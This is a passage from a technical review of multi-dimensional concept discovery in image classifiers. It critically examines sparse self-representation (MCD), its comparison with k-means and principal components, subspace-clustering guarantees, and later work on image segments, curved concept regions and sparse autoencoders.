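The totals are rough, because the product of two averages isn't the average of the products. Vielhaben and colleagues stress that it took about 30 times as many one-dimensional concepts to reach the same completeness, but those concepts used fewer dimensions in total, about 147 against 212. Self-representation divides the description of w into a few groups without making it more compact. This grouping helps only if the groups make sense to a user.

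All three methods did much better than random subspaces with the same total dimensions, which would have an η between about 0.07 and 0.10. The directions that vary most in the activations are therefore also important to the classifier, and principal component analysis finds them without clustering.

If fewer concepts are better, k-means does best, with 2.7. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that a method can cover the feature space with a few very broad concepts, and argue for a balance between the number of concepts and how distinct they are. They prefer self-representation because its concepts have 41 percent fewer dimensions than those of k-means and lie farther apart.

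Part of that difference may come from the set-up. Fixing η lets the number of groups vary, and larger groups usually contain more variation and need more dimensions. Comparing both methods with five groups would show how much of the gap remains. Self-representation also discards the quarter of the vectors with the largest l1 norms before it forms the groups. The k-means variant works directly on the features, so it has no such norms to filter by. If it kept all the vectors, the unusual ones would have added dimensions to its groups.

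The gap in distance is harder to explain by size alone. Two random 44-dimensional subspaces of a 2,048-dimensional space are about 1.45 apart, and two random 75-dimensional ones are about 1.41 apart. Both methods therefore found concepts closer together than random subspaces, and the difference was much larger for k-means. This fits the idea that k-means splits vectors from one subspace between groups, but outliers in both groups could have a similar effect.

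Vielhaben and colleagues also judged by eye how broad the concepts looked on photographs from the basketball, golden retriever and airliner classes. They called the self-representation concepts "medium broad" and the k-means concepts "very broad". With principal components and with the orthogonal variant, one concept looked broad and the others narrow. Basketball wasn't among the ten classes in the table. Nobody rated the maps without knowing which method had produced them.

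### Why perpendicular concepts leave one dominant part

The orthogonal variant has the same joint span as the original concepts, so it has the same η. But its concepts looked quite different: one was relevant, and several hardly activated. Vielhaben and colleagues take this as evidence that orthogonal concepts are less faithful to the network.

The construction favours this result because it first chooses the concept that covers the largest share of w, then keeps only the part of each later concept that is perpendicular to those already chosen. Suppose a dog's head and fur correspond to two directions 30 degrees apart, and w is the sum of a unit vector in each. If the head is chosen first, it accounts for 93 percent of the squared length of w and the fur for 7 percent. Without the rotation, the two have equal relevance.

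In a photograph of a golden retriever, self-representation separated the head from the fur, but the two methods with perpendicular concepts did not. The example shows that perpendicular concepts can fail to separate related parts. The class score is exactly the same under both divisions, so the example doesn't show which one the network uses.

### Removing concepts one at a time

The removal test from ACE is a check that doesn't depend on η. With both the orthogonal variant and principal components, accuracy hardly changed after the first removal. Accuracy fell more steeply with self-representation than with k-means or ACE.

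Each position goes to the concept whose part of the feature vector is longest there, or to the remainder, which the test never removes. A concept's region therefore depends on the other concepts and the remainder. With only two or three concepts, each region can cover much of the object, and the test can't remove a small area such as the head separately.

Vielhaben and colleagues removed only as many concepts as the class with the fewest had, so that every point on the curves would average all ten classes. K-means averaged 2.7 concepts per class, so at least one class had two or fewer, and the k-means curve has at most two removals. The self-representation curve has at most four. The two methods can therefore be compared over at most the first two removals.

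The steeper fall is still the best evidence in favour of self-representation, because the test takes the size of the regions into account. It suggests that the method's regions more closely match what the classifier needs. But the method also uses a graph, spectral clustering and outlier removal, while the other runs k-means on the raw features. Spectral clustering of a simple nearest-neighbour graph, with the same outliers removed, would show how much self-representation itself contributes. That control matters because such a graph beat both l1 solvers on the Coil-100 photographs in 2016.

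### What the stability under γ means

Vielhaben and colleagues report that the results were not sensitive to γ between 5 and 50, but they give no figures. A simple calculation shows when to expect such stability. The table gives the l1 norm of the weights for a unit vector in a plane with two helpers, one on each side at the same angle, under a pure l1 penalty.

| Angle to the helpers | γ = 5 | γ = 10 | γ = 50 |
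|---|---|---|---|
| 18° | 0.83 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 60° | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.92 |
| 78° | 0.18 | 2.50 | 4.35 |

A tenfold change in γ has little effect on a vector with close helpers but a large effect on an isolated one. The stability therefore suggests that most feature vectors have others close by, at least after outlier removal. This is good for coverage, but it also means that l1 minimisation may mostly select near neighbours, in which case the graph would differ less from a nearest-neighbour graph than the theory suggests.

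The rule for a group's intrinsic dimension probably matters more for the comparison, because it determines how many principal components each concept keeps. A looser rule gives every concept more dimensions, so η reaches 0.5 with fewer concepts. The count of 4.8 therefore depends on that rule as well as on the activations.

### Three classifiers with five concepts

Vielhaben and colleagues then used self-representation to compare three networks: ResNet50 with its original weights, ResNet50v2, and the Swin transformer Swin-T. The last column gives η for the beach wagon (a type of estate car) class, with five concepts for each network.

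| Network | Channels | Accuracy on the ten classes | η with five concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| ResNet50v2 | 2,048 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The gap between the two ResNets is large and isn't specific to beach wagons. Averaged over the ten classes, ResNet50 had a higher η with three concepts than ResNet50v2 had with 30. The two networks share an architecture, so the difference must come from training. The newer training procedure used a multilabel loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

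Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the features of ResNet50v2 have a richer structure. That is plausible, but η can also be low because w has large components in directions where the activations hardly vary, as in the example with w = (3, 4). These components would lower η without affecting many predictions. Measuring how much of the actual class scores comes from the remainder would help distinguish the two explanations.

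Swin-T scores similarly to ResNet50 but has fewer channels. Concepts with 200 dimensions in total would reach an η of 0.26 by chance in Swin-T, compared with 0.10 in a ResNet. Swin-T's smaller number of channels may therefore partly explain why the scores are similar.

The result also limits the main comparison. ResNet50 reaches an η of 0.5 with at most three concepts, so matching the methods at that value would leave very few of its concepts to compare. The figure of 4.8 concepts is for ResNet50v2.

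The visual descriptions are less consistent than the scores. For beach wagons, Vielhaben and colleagues identify ResNet50's concepts as car body, windows, roof, wheels and street, and call them narrower than those of the other two networks. They later conclude that ResNet50 and Swin-T rely on broader concepts and ResNet50v2 on narrower ones. They may mean breadth in the image in one place and in the feature space in the other, but this inconsistency makes the term unreliable as a measure.

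### When the split is unique

The relevances have a definite meaning only if a vector can be divided among the concepts in just one way. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that the concept subspaces are pairwise disjoint, and say this held in all their experiments, but pairwise disjointness doesn't guarantee a unique division.

The three lines at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in the plane are pairwise disjoint, yet the vector (1, 0) lies on the first line and is also the sum of one unit vector from each of the other two. If the lines are concepts, the first could therefore have all of the relevance or none. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest treating any intersection of two subspaces as a separate concept, but this does not help here because the lines meet only at the origin.

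The split is unique exactly when the subspaces are independent. *Analysis and Improvement of Low Rank Representation for Subspace segmentation* (2011) uses uniqueness as the definition of independence. Independent subspaces can't have more dimensions in total than the layer has channels. The main results have about 212 dimensions in 2,048 channels, well within this limit, so the split is probably unique there. For Swin-T, Vielhaben and colleagues tried up to 30 concepts in 768 channels. Thirty concepts can be independent only if they average no more than 25.6 dimensions each.

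Independence alone doesn't make the split stable either. Suppose two concepts are lines 10 degrees apart, and a vector in their plane is perpendicular to the first line. The vector's unique split has a part along the first line that is 5.7 times as long as the vector, and a slightly longer part along the second line that points in almost the opposite direction. The activation map would show the first concept strongly, although the vector is perpendicular to it. When concepts are close together, small changes in their fitted subspaces can therefore change the relevances a lot.

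### What sparsity has to add

If the concept subspaces are independent and the data has no noise, minimising the l2 norm is also subspace-preserving, so separating the concepts doesn't require sparse weights.

Lu, Min and colleagues (2014), in *Robust and Efficient Subspace Segmentation via Least Squares Regression*, showed that the choice of penalty matters little when the subspaces are independent and each has enough vectors. Any penalty then gives nonzero weights only between vectors in the same subspace, provided that reordering the vectors doesn't change its value and deleting nonzero weights between groups always lowers it. The l1 norm, the l2 norm and the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values, which the low-rank methods use) all meet these conditions.

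Lu and colleagues preferred the l2 norm because l1 minimisation can produce too few links within a group. They proved that the l2 penalty gives nearly identical vectors nearly identical weights, which links more members of a group. They also reported better results with l2 than with l1 on the Hopkins 155 videos and the Extended Yale B faces.

The l2 version is easy to compute. With M = (ΦᵀΦ + I/γ)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, the weights are

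c_ij = −M_ij/M_jj for i ≠ j, and c_jj = 0.

Vielhaben and colleagues compared sparse self-representation with k-means and principal components, but not with dense self-representation, so their results can't show whether sparsity helped. Dense self-representation would have been a feasible control for MCD because one matrix inversion gives all the weights, and for 15,000 feature vectors the matrix takes about 1.8 gigabytes in double precision.

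The argument for sparsity is that it handles noise better. When the method allows a reconstruction error, the l2 weight of vector i is γφ_iᵀ(φ_j − Φc_j), so every vector that isn't perpendicular to the error gets some weight, including vectors from other concepts. Lu and colleagues' guarantee for this version requires perpendicular subspaces. The l1 penalty gives zero weight to vectors whose inner product with the error is small, and Wang and Xu proved in 2013 that this can restrict the weights to vectors from the correct subspace despite noise.

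Even so, the unwanted l2 weights may do little harm. Suppose a concept has 3,000 vectors with an average absolute weight of 0.5, and the other 12,000 vectors in the pool have an average of 0.05. Those 12,000 vectors then receive 29 percent of the total weight. If this unwanted weight is spread evenly over four other groups of equal size, spectral clustering still finds all five groups. Sparsity would matter more if the unwanted weight were concentrated on one similar concept, such as livery next to windows.

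### The measured angles and the guarantees

The measured distances between concepts are also too small for all the concepts to meet the theory's angle condition for l1 minimisation. At 44 dimensions, the condition requires the smallest angle between any two subspaces to be more than about 81 degrees. The average distance between concepts is 1.19 radians, or about 68 degrees. The distance for each pair is the root mean square of its principal angles, and the smallest of those angles can't be larger than that, so the smallest angle is at most about 68 degrees on average.

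The condition would be difficult to satisfy anyway. Two random 44-dimensional subspaces in 2,048 channels have a smallest angle of about 73 degrees, although most of their principal angles are closer to 90. To satisfy the condition, concepts of this size would have to be closer to perpendicular than random subspaces are, which is unlikely for concepts that occur together, such as car body and windows.

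The average distance does not determine how the concepts are arranged. A distance of 1.19 is compatible with 44 principal angles of 68 degrees each, but also with about 19 shared dimensions and 25 perpendicular ones. In the second case, the concepts would not be disjoint. Reporting the smallest angle for each pair would show whether the concepts are disjoint and how stable the relevances are.

The guarantee for randomly placed subspaces doesn't cover these concepts either. For 15,000 vectors divided evenly among five concepts, it allows only about 12 dimensions per concept. Soltanolkotabi and Candès estimated that a version of this bound for large numbers of channels was 8 to 10 times stricter than their simulations required. If the same factor applied here, the method could handle 44 dimensions. But their simulations used a space of only 50 dimensions, and the MCD concepts are closer together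 than random subspaces.

The independent-subspace theorem fits the measured dimensions best, but it gives sparsity no advantage. It also assumes that vectors lie exactly in their subspaces, while MCD keeps only the main components of each group.

All these checks use the subspaces that MCD fitted, which may differ from the ones the network's activations lie near. If the clustering put some window vectors into the livery group, the fitted livery subspace would gain dimensions and move closer to the windows. Both changes would make the guarantees look harder to meet than they are for the true groups. Discarding a quarter of the vectors could make them look easier to meet, because it removes variation that belongs to a concept.

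## 2024 to 2026: curved regions, image segments and learned dictionaries

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers replaced MCD's flat subspaces with curved regions and its grid positions with image segments. Others described each vector using a learned set of directions instead of other data vectors. Two of these studies compared their results directly with MCD's.

### Curved regions

A concept can vary in only one way and still span many dimensions. Suppose a pattern rotates through an angle t and its feature vector is (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t). These vectors form a closed curve, but they span all four dimensions. The concept's subspace therefore includes vectors far from the curve, such as (1, 0, −1, 0), which has length 1.41 and is 1.32 away from the nearest point on the curve.

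*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) argues that a wrong assumption about a concept's shape distorts any score of how close a vector is to the concept, and that linearity is hard to verify. The paper therefore defines a concept as a low-dimensional region of any shape, called a manifold. Its aim is to compare layers and models, not to explain individual classifications.

They replaced self-representation with two standard algorithms. UMAP maps the vectors to a space of at most 50 dimensions in a way that tends to keep near neighbours together. HDBSCAN then groups the vectors into dense regions separated by sparse ones. It finds the number of groups itself, labels isolated vectors as noise and gives each vector a degree of membership in every group.

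This approach again groups vectors by distance, so it would probably put p = (9, 1, 0) and r = (9, 0, 1) in the same group, although they lie in different planes. It also needs a chain of close neighbours to connect different variants of a concept. In the basketball example, a shirt at (2, 1.5, 1.5) is halfway between the red shirt (2, 3, 0) and the blue one (2, 0, 3). Self-representation can link all three by writing the middle shirt as the sum of the other two, each with a weight of 0.5, while a density method needs many shirts in between.

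Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on four vision transformers with the same architecture. One was trained on labelled photographs (supervised), one on images and captions (CLIP), and two on images alone (DINO and MAE). They assumed that neighbouring layers should group the vectors most similarly, so for each layer they found the layer with the best-matching groups and checked whether it was a neighbour. The table gives the share of layers whose best match was a neighbour, in the order supervised, CLIP, DINO, MAE. The whole-image vectors come from a separate summary position in the transformer.

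| Method | Patch vectors | Whole-image vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.45, 0.90, 1.00, 0.60 | 0.75, 0.72, 0.50, 0.33 |
| MCD | 0.81, 0.90, 0.81, 0.70 | 0.33, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 |
| k-means | 0.90, 0.90, 0.81, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.91, 0.50, 0.66 |
| UMAP with HDBSCAN | 0.90, 1.00, 0.90, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.83, 0.75 |

K-means did at least as well as MCD in all eight cases. With twelve layers, choosing the best match at random would give about 0.17 on average, so MCD's result for whole-image vectors was no better than chance in three of the four models.

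This result counts against MCD as a way to compare layers, but it may be only weak evidence about the quality of MCD's groups. The test used membership scores, which for MCD came from projecting each vector onto every concept subspace. If the subspaces are large and overlap, a vector projects strongly onto many of them and the scores hardly distinguish the concepts, even if the clustering was good. MCD and k-means also had to use the number of concepts HDBSCAN found.

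The new method also has problems. HDBSCAN labelled a fairly large share of the vectors as noise, possibly because the sample was too thin in places. Agreement between two runs with different starting points was about 0.84 in the late layers of most models. When each vector belongs to exactly one group, this measure is the share of vector pairs that both runs put together or both keep apart, and two unrelated groupings into ten equal groups would score 0.82. Here vectors can belong partly to several groups, so the chance level may differ, but 0.84 alone isn't strong evidence of stability.

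### Image segments instead of grid positions

Grobrugge complains that MCD's concepts are hard to understand, partly because of the grid. Its positions rarely line up with the edges of objects, so the enlarged concept maps look blocky and ambiguous. The MCD paper also included no formal test of whether other people could recognise the concepts.

Grobrugge's alternative, HU-MCD, changes the vectors but keeps sparse subspace clustering:

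1. The Segment Anything Model, an existing tool for outlining objects and their parts, divides 400 photographs of a class into segments.
2. The classifier processes each segment separately and produces one feature vector for it.
3. Sparse subspace clustering groups these vectors. The number of groups is the average number of segments per photograph.
4. The fitting of subspaces and the relevance scores follow MCD.

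Grobrugge counts a group as a concept only if it contains more than 50 segments.

A convolutional network requires a complete rectangular image, which complicates the second step. HU-MCD passes a mask through the network along with the image and discards activations that depend only on the hidden area, whereas ACE fills that area with grey. The first convolutional layer still receives the full image, because masking the image there could blur the outline of a small part such as a tyre.

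Segments also overlap much less than the patches corresponding to neighbouring grid positions, so the graph is less likely to group vectors by photograph. But there are fewer segments. If photographs averaged eight segments, the pool would contain 3,200 vectors of 2,048 channels each, which is thin coverage for concepts with dozens of dimensions.

In Grobrugge's user study, 41 people each judged five examples from each of three methods. Each example showed a photograph with one highlighted region and five candidate concepts from the same class. Participants chose the concept they thought the region belonged to, marked the concepts they could recognise, and described those in one or two words.

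| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable and described uniquely | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

MCD did worst at the main task, although participants called half of its concepts recognisable. This may be because their descriptions of different MCD concepts were almost as similar as their descriptions of the same concept, as the last two rows show. For example, they could recognise a picture of an aeroplane without being able to say which of several aeroplane concepts it showed.

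The study may have made this worse by requiring at least five MCD concepts per class. In the 2023 experiments, three were enough for ResNet50 to reach a completeness of 0.5. Requiring more groups than the activations support would split similar vectors between groups and produce near-duplicate concepts.

MCD and HU-MCD both use self-representation, so it can't explain the gap between them, and most of the improvement probably comes from the segments. The segmentation model learned from outlines that people drew around objects, so it supplies human categories before the clustering starts. This makes the concepts easier to recognise but limits what the method can find, since a pattern that covers only part of a segment can't form its own group. Running k-means on the same segment vectors would have shown what sparse self-representation adds, but the study compared only the three complete methods.

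Grobrugge also removed concepts from photographs one at a time and added concepts to an empty image. HU-MCD again did best in both tests, though its lead over MCD was small at some points in the second.

### Self-representation on a vision-language model

Published uses of sparse self-representation on language or vision-language models appear rare. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders* (Puścian, 2026) presents work in progress on SigLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors in a shared space. The two networks don't interact while processing their inputs, so Puścian applies MCD to each separately and compares the results.

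For images, the method groups a sample of 5,000 patch vectors with 768 channels into six concepts. A simple classifier trained on top of the frozen network then predicts which patches show a person, an animal, a vehicle or another type of entity.

Some groups closely matched visible objects. In one photograph, one concept covered a dog and another its leash. The relevance scores were less clear. For a photograph of someone on a bicycle, the concept that contributed most to "vehicle" covered the rider and the ground, not the bicycle. For an excavator, two concepts contributed +132 and +129, two others contributed −89 and −75, and no concept isolated the vehicle.

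The image and text concepts also agreed only for some types of entity. For matched images and captions, the correlation between the concepts' activations was 0.86 for clothing, 0.36 for people and −0.47 for vehicles.

The average cosine between two SigLIP word vectors was 0.625 (an angle of 51 degrees), so even the vectors of unrelated words point in fairly similar directions. Removing the two strongest shared directions lowered this average to zero, and the average for image patches fell from 0.274 to 0.007. Skipping this step could affect any method based on self-representation, because a large common component can make vectors from different concepts useful for reconstructing one another.

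Puścian lists sensitivity to noise and entangled concepts among the open problems. Another problem is that the relevance formula projects each vector onto every concept separately. The contributions add up correctly only if the concepts are perpendicular, but the concepts MCD found in ResNet50v2 were about 68 degrees apart on average.

### Learned directions instead of data vectors

A sparse autoencoder writes each feature vector as

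φ ≈ z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m,

where d₁ to d_m are learned directions, the same for all vectors, and most of the weights z are zero. Self-representation has the same form, with other data vectors in place of the learned directions.

The two methods compute their weights differently. A sparse autoencoder uses an encoder, which multiplies φ by a matrix, adds a constant and sets most of the results to zero, for example all but the K largest. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together until weighted sums of the directions reproduce the data well.

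On large datasets, a sparse autoencoder has far fewer values to learn than sparse self-representation. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on more than 250 million vectors from DINOv2, a vision transformer. With 3,840 directions and 768 channels, the encoder and the directions together have about 6 million weights, regardless of the number of vectors. The self-representation coefficient matrix for the same vectors would have about 6 × 10¹⁶ entries.

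An autoencoder also needs less computation for new vectors, because it passes each one through the encoder once, while self-representation has to solve a new optimisation problem. MCD avoids this by projecting new vectors onto the subspaces it has already fitted, but it then no longer uses the weights that defined the groups. However, the autoencoder's single-layer encoder may miss a better combination that optimisation would find.

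Self-representation should in principle be more stable than an autoencoder. Its objective is convex and needs no random starting point, although the choice of sample and the k-means step still introduce some randomness. Training an autoencoder is not a convex problem. Fel and colleagues trained the same autoencoder four times with different random seeds, matched the directions from different runs as closely as possible and measured the average cosine between matched directions. For an autoencoder that keeps the K largest weights, the average was only 0.54.

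They interpret a value near 0.5 to mean that about half the directions recur and the rest are new. The average alone doesn't show this, since it would also be 0.54 if every direction had moved by 57 degrees. Either way, a concept from one run may have no close counterpart in the next. Older factorisation methods reached 0.93 but reproduced the activations much less accurately. The comparison doesn't include sparse self-representation.

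### Tying the directions to the data

To make the directions more stable, Fel and colleagues required each one to be a weighted average of data vectors, with no negative weights. This brings the autoencoder closer to self-representation, because it now reconstructs each vector as a combination of data vectors. For example, if d₁ is the average of φ₁ and φ₂, and d₂ equals φ₃, then 2d₁ + 3d₂ is φ₁ + φ₂ + 3φ₃. Unlike self-representation, the autoencoder can combine data vectors only through a limited set of shared averages.

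That limit replaces the zero diagonal. Some data vectors could serve as their own directions, but most can't, because there are only 2,000 directions for millions of vectors.

Learning a weight for every data vector would take too much computation, so they first reduced the data to 32,000 k-means centres and averaged those instead. They also let each direction move a short distance from its average. The table compares this relaxed version with the ordinary autoencoder on DINOv2, using 2,000 directions.

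| | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions tied to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Average cosine between runs | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Stable rank of the directions | 141.6 | 5.9 |
| Coherence of the directions | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Stability improves with almost no loss of accuracy, but the last two rows are a reason for some caution. Stable rank is the total squared size of a set of vectors divided by the part that lies along their strongest common direction. A low value means that a few directions dominate, and the high coherence suggests that some of the learned directions are nearly identical. Matches between runs are easier to find when the directions are so close together.

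The starting directions may also explain some of the agreement between separate runs. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the k-means centres, so if runs use the same centres, they start from the same directions.

Another test gives better evidence that the restriction is useful. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of images in which each image was a collage of four objects from a known list. They then checked whether every object had a learned direction that detected it. Average accuracy was about 95 to 96 percent with directions tied to the data, 81 to 83 percent with the ordinary autoencoder, and 76 to 77 percent with k-means.

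### When a concept spreads over several directions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a concept is a curved region rather than a single direction. They found that in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days of the week form a loop and the activations for colours form a curved surface. Moving the activations along these shapes changed the model's output smoothly, so the shapes affect its behaviour.

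An autoencoder can represent such a region in two ways. For a circle of hues in a plane, it can use a few directions that span the plane and are available for every hue, or it can cover the circle with, say, twelve directions that each respond only to hues near their own. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders in practice mix the two, using more directions than they need, with some responding to narrow ranges and others to broad ones. A user who inspects one direction at a time is therefore unlikely to notice the circle.

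Capture, like subspace-preserving recovery, requires the nonzero weights for a concept to fall on vectors from its subspace. It is stricter because it also requires every reconstruction to use the same small set of directions. Self-representation can use different data vectors for each reconstruction and group them afterwards with the graph.

Their theorem guarantees that an idealised sparse decoder captures a concept in a k-dimensional subspace if k of the dictionary's directions span that subspace, the reconstruction error is small and every pair of directions in the dictionary has an inner product below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 0.33 for two dimensions and 0.2 for three. The ordinary autoencoders that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2 had coherences between 0.56 and 0.84. If coherence there means the largest inner product between two directions, the theorem doesn't cover even a two-dimensional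 concept in those dictionaries.

The proof uses the older theory of sparse solutions, so it again needs the restriction on nearly parallel vectors that subspace clustering theory had avoided.

Bhalla and colleagues also looked for concepts by grouping directions after training. They fitted a model of which directions tend to be active together and which exclude each other, then used strong links of both kinds to group them. On synthetic data, the groups matched the known shapes. This resembles the graph step in subspace clustering, but the nodes are 512 learned directions instead of thousands of data vectors.

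### Blocks of directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds the groups into the autoencoder from the start. Its block-sparse featurizers divide the directions into blocks of b directions and switch whole blocks on or off. An activation is then a sum of a few points, one from the subspace of each active block.

The length of a block's weight vector determines whether the block is active. Suppose two blocks have the weights (3, 4) and (0, 4.5), and only one may stay active. An ordinary autoencoder that kept the largest single weight would keep 4.5, but the block version keeps (3, 4), which has length 5. The block version also allows negative weights, because two directions can reach only a wedge of the plane they span if their weights must be positive.

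Fel and colleagues tested three versions. The first keeps only the k longest blocks, the second also makes the directions within each block perpendicular, and the third shrinks all blocks and removes the short ones. On synthetic sums of known circles, spheres and other shapes, all three recovered individual shapes well, explaining 93% to 97% of the variance, compared with 53% for an ordinary autoencoder.

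The synthetic data follow the model that the method assumes, so the result shows that training works when that model is right. The same applies to a test in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026), which summed four of 256 known features in a 768-dimensional space. The paper's grouped autoencoder needed an average of 1.2 groups of width 16 to cover a 16-dimensional feature, close to the minimum of one.

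Real activations have no known correct answer, and larger blocks always reproduce them better. Fel and colleagues therefore counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy, including the list of active blocks, their weights and the remaining error. Blocks make the list much shorter. With 32 weights allowed in both cases, naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits, while naming 32 separate directions out of 16,384 takes about 330.

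For DINOv3, a newer vision transformer, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. The average block had a stable rank of about three, even when blocks could span up to 16 dimensions.

A concept with a stable rank of three can span more than three dimensions. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, researchers had found separate neurons for curves at different orientations. A single block covered all orientations, with 59, 18 and 12 percent of its variance in patterns that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn. Each pattern needs a plane, so the three take up six dimensions. If the variance is split evenly within each plane, the stable rank is only about 3.4. The orientation is a single number, as in the rotating pattern at the start of this section.

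Two further tests looked at what the blocks represent. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models under a moving light and found a DINOv3 block whose strength followed the brightness of the scene, regardless of the object. In the image generator SDXL, setting the value of a "pretzel" block changed the type of pretzel in the picture. Changing a network's output in this way is more direct evidence that it uses a concept than finding a cluster in its activations, though the evidence here consists of example images.

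### One subspace per vector or a sum of several

Fel and colleagues say MCD is, to their knowledge, the first method to treat concepts as truly multi-dimensional. They object to the clustering step's assumption that each vector belongs to one subspace. If an activation is a sum of points from several subspaces, the similarity matrix no longer shows which concepts the activation contains.

Suppose a patch's feature vector is the sum of a part for the object and a part for the lighting. Then

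wheel in sun = wheel in shade + window in sun − window in shade.

This self-representation is exact, but it links the sunlit wheel to every other combination. If the pool contains many sunlit wheels, l1 minimisation will tend to select those instead, and the graph may split into four groups, one for each combination. Non-overlapping groups cannot include both "wheel" and "sunlight" as concepts, because a sunlit wheel would have to belong to both.

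The objection applies less to the rest of MCD, because after clustering, MCD writes each vector as a sum of parts from several concepts. The question is therefore whether clustering can still find useful subspaces while assigning each vector to only one group.

A result in the same work suggests that subspaces learned by assuming each activation comes from one region can sometimes explain more when sums of them are allowed. Shafran and colleagues' MFA, another method from 2026, also makes this assumption. In the synthetic test, it explained only 0.38 of the variance of individual shapes. When Fel and colleagues kept MFA's subspaces but allowed sums of them, the figure rose to 0.88. MFA doesn't use self-representation, and the comparison didn't include MCD, so it is unclear whether MCD's subspaces would improve in the same way.

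Sums of subspaces might also explain why MCD's concepts are so large. They averaged 44 dimensions in ResNet50v2, while blocks in DINOv3 had a stable rank of about three, though the networks and the ways of counting dimensions differ. If every patch in a group combines the same 15 three-dimensional concepts, the group could span 45 dimensions. MCD would then return as a single concept what a block-sparse featurizer would separate into 15.
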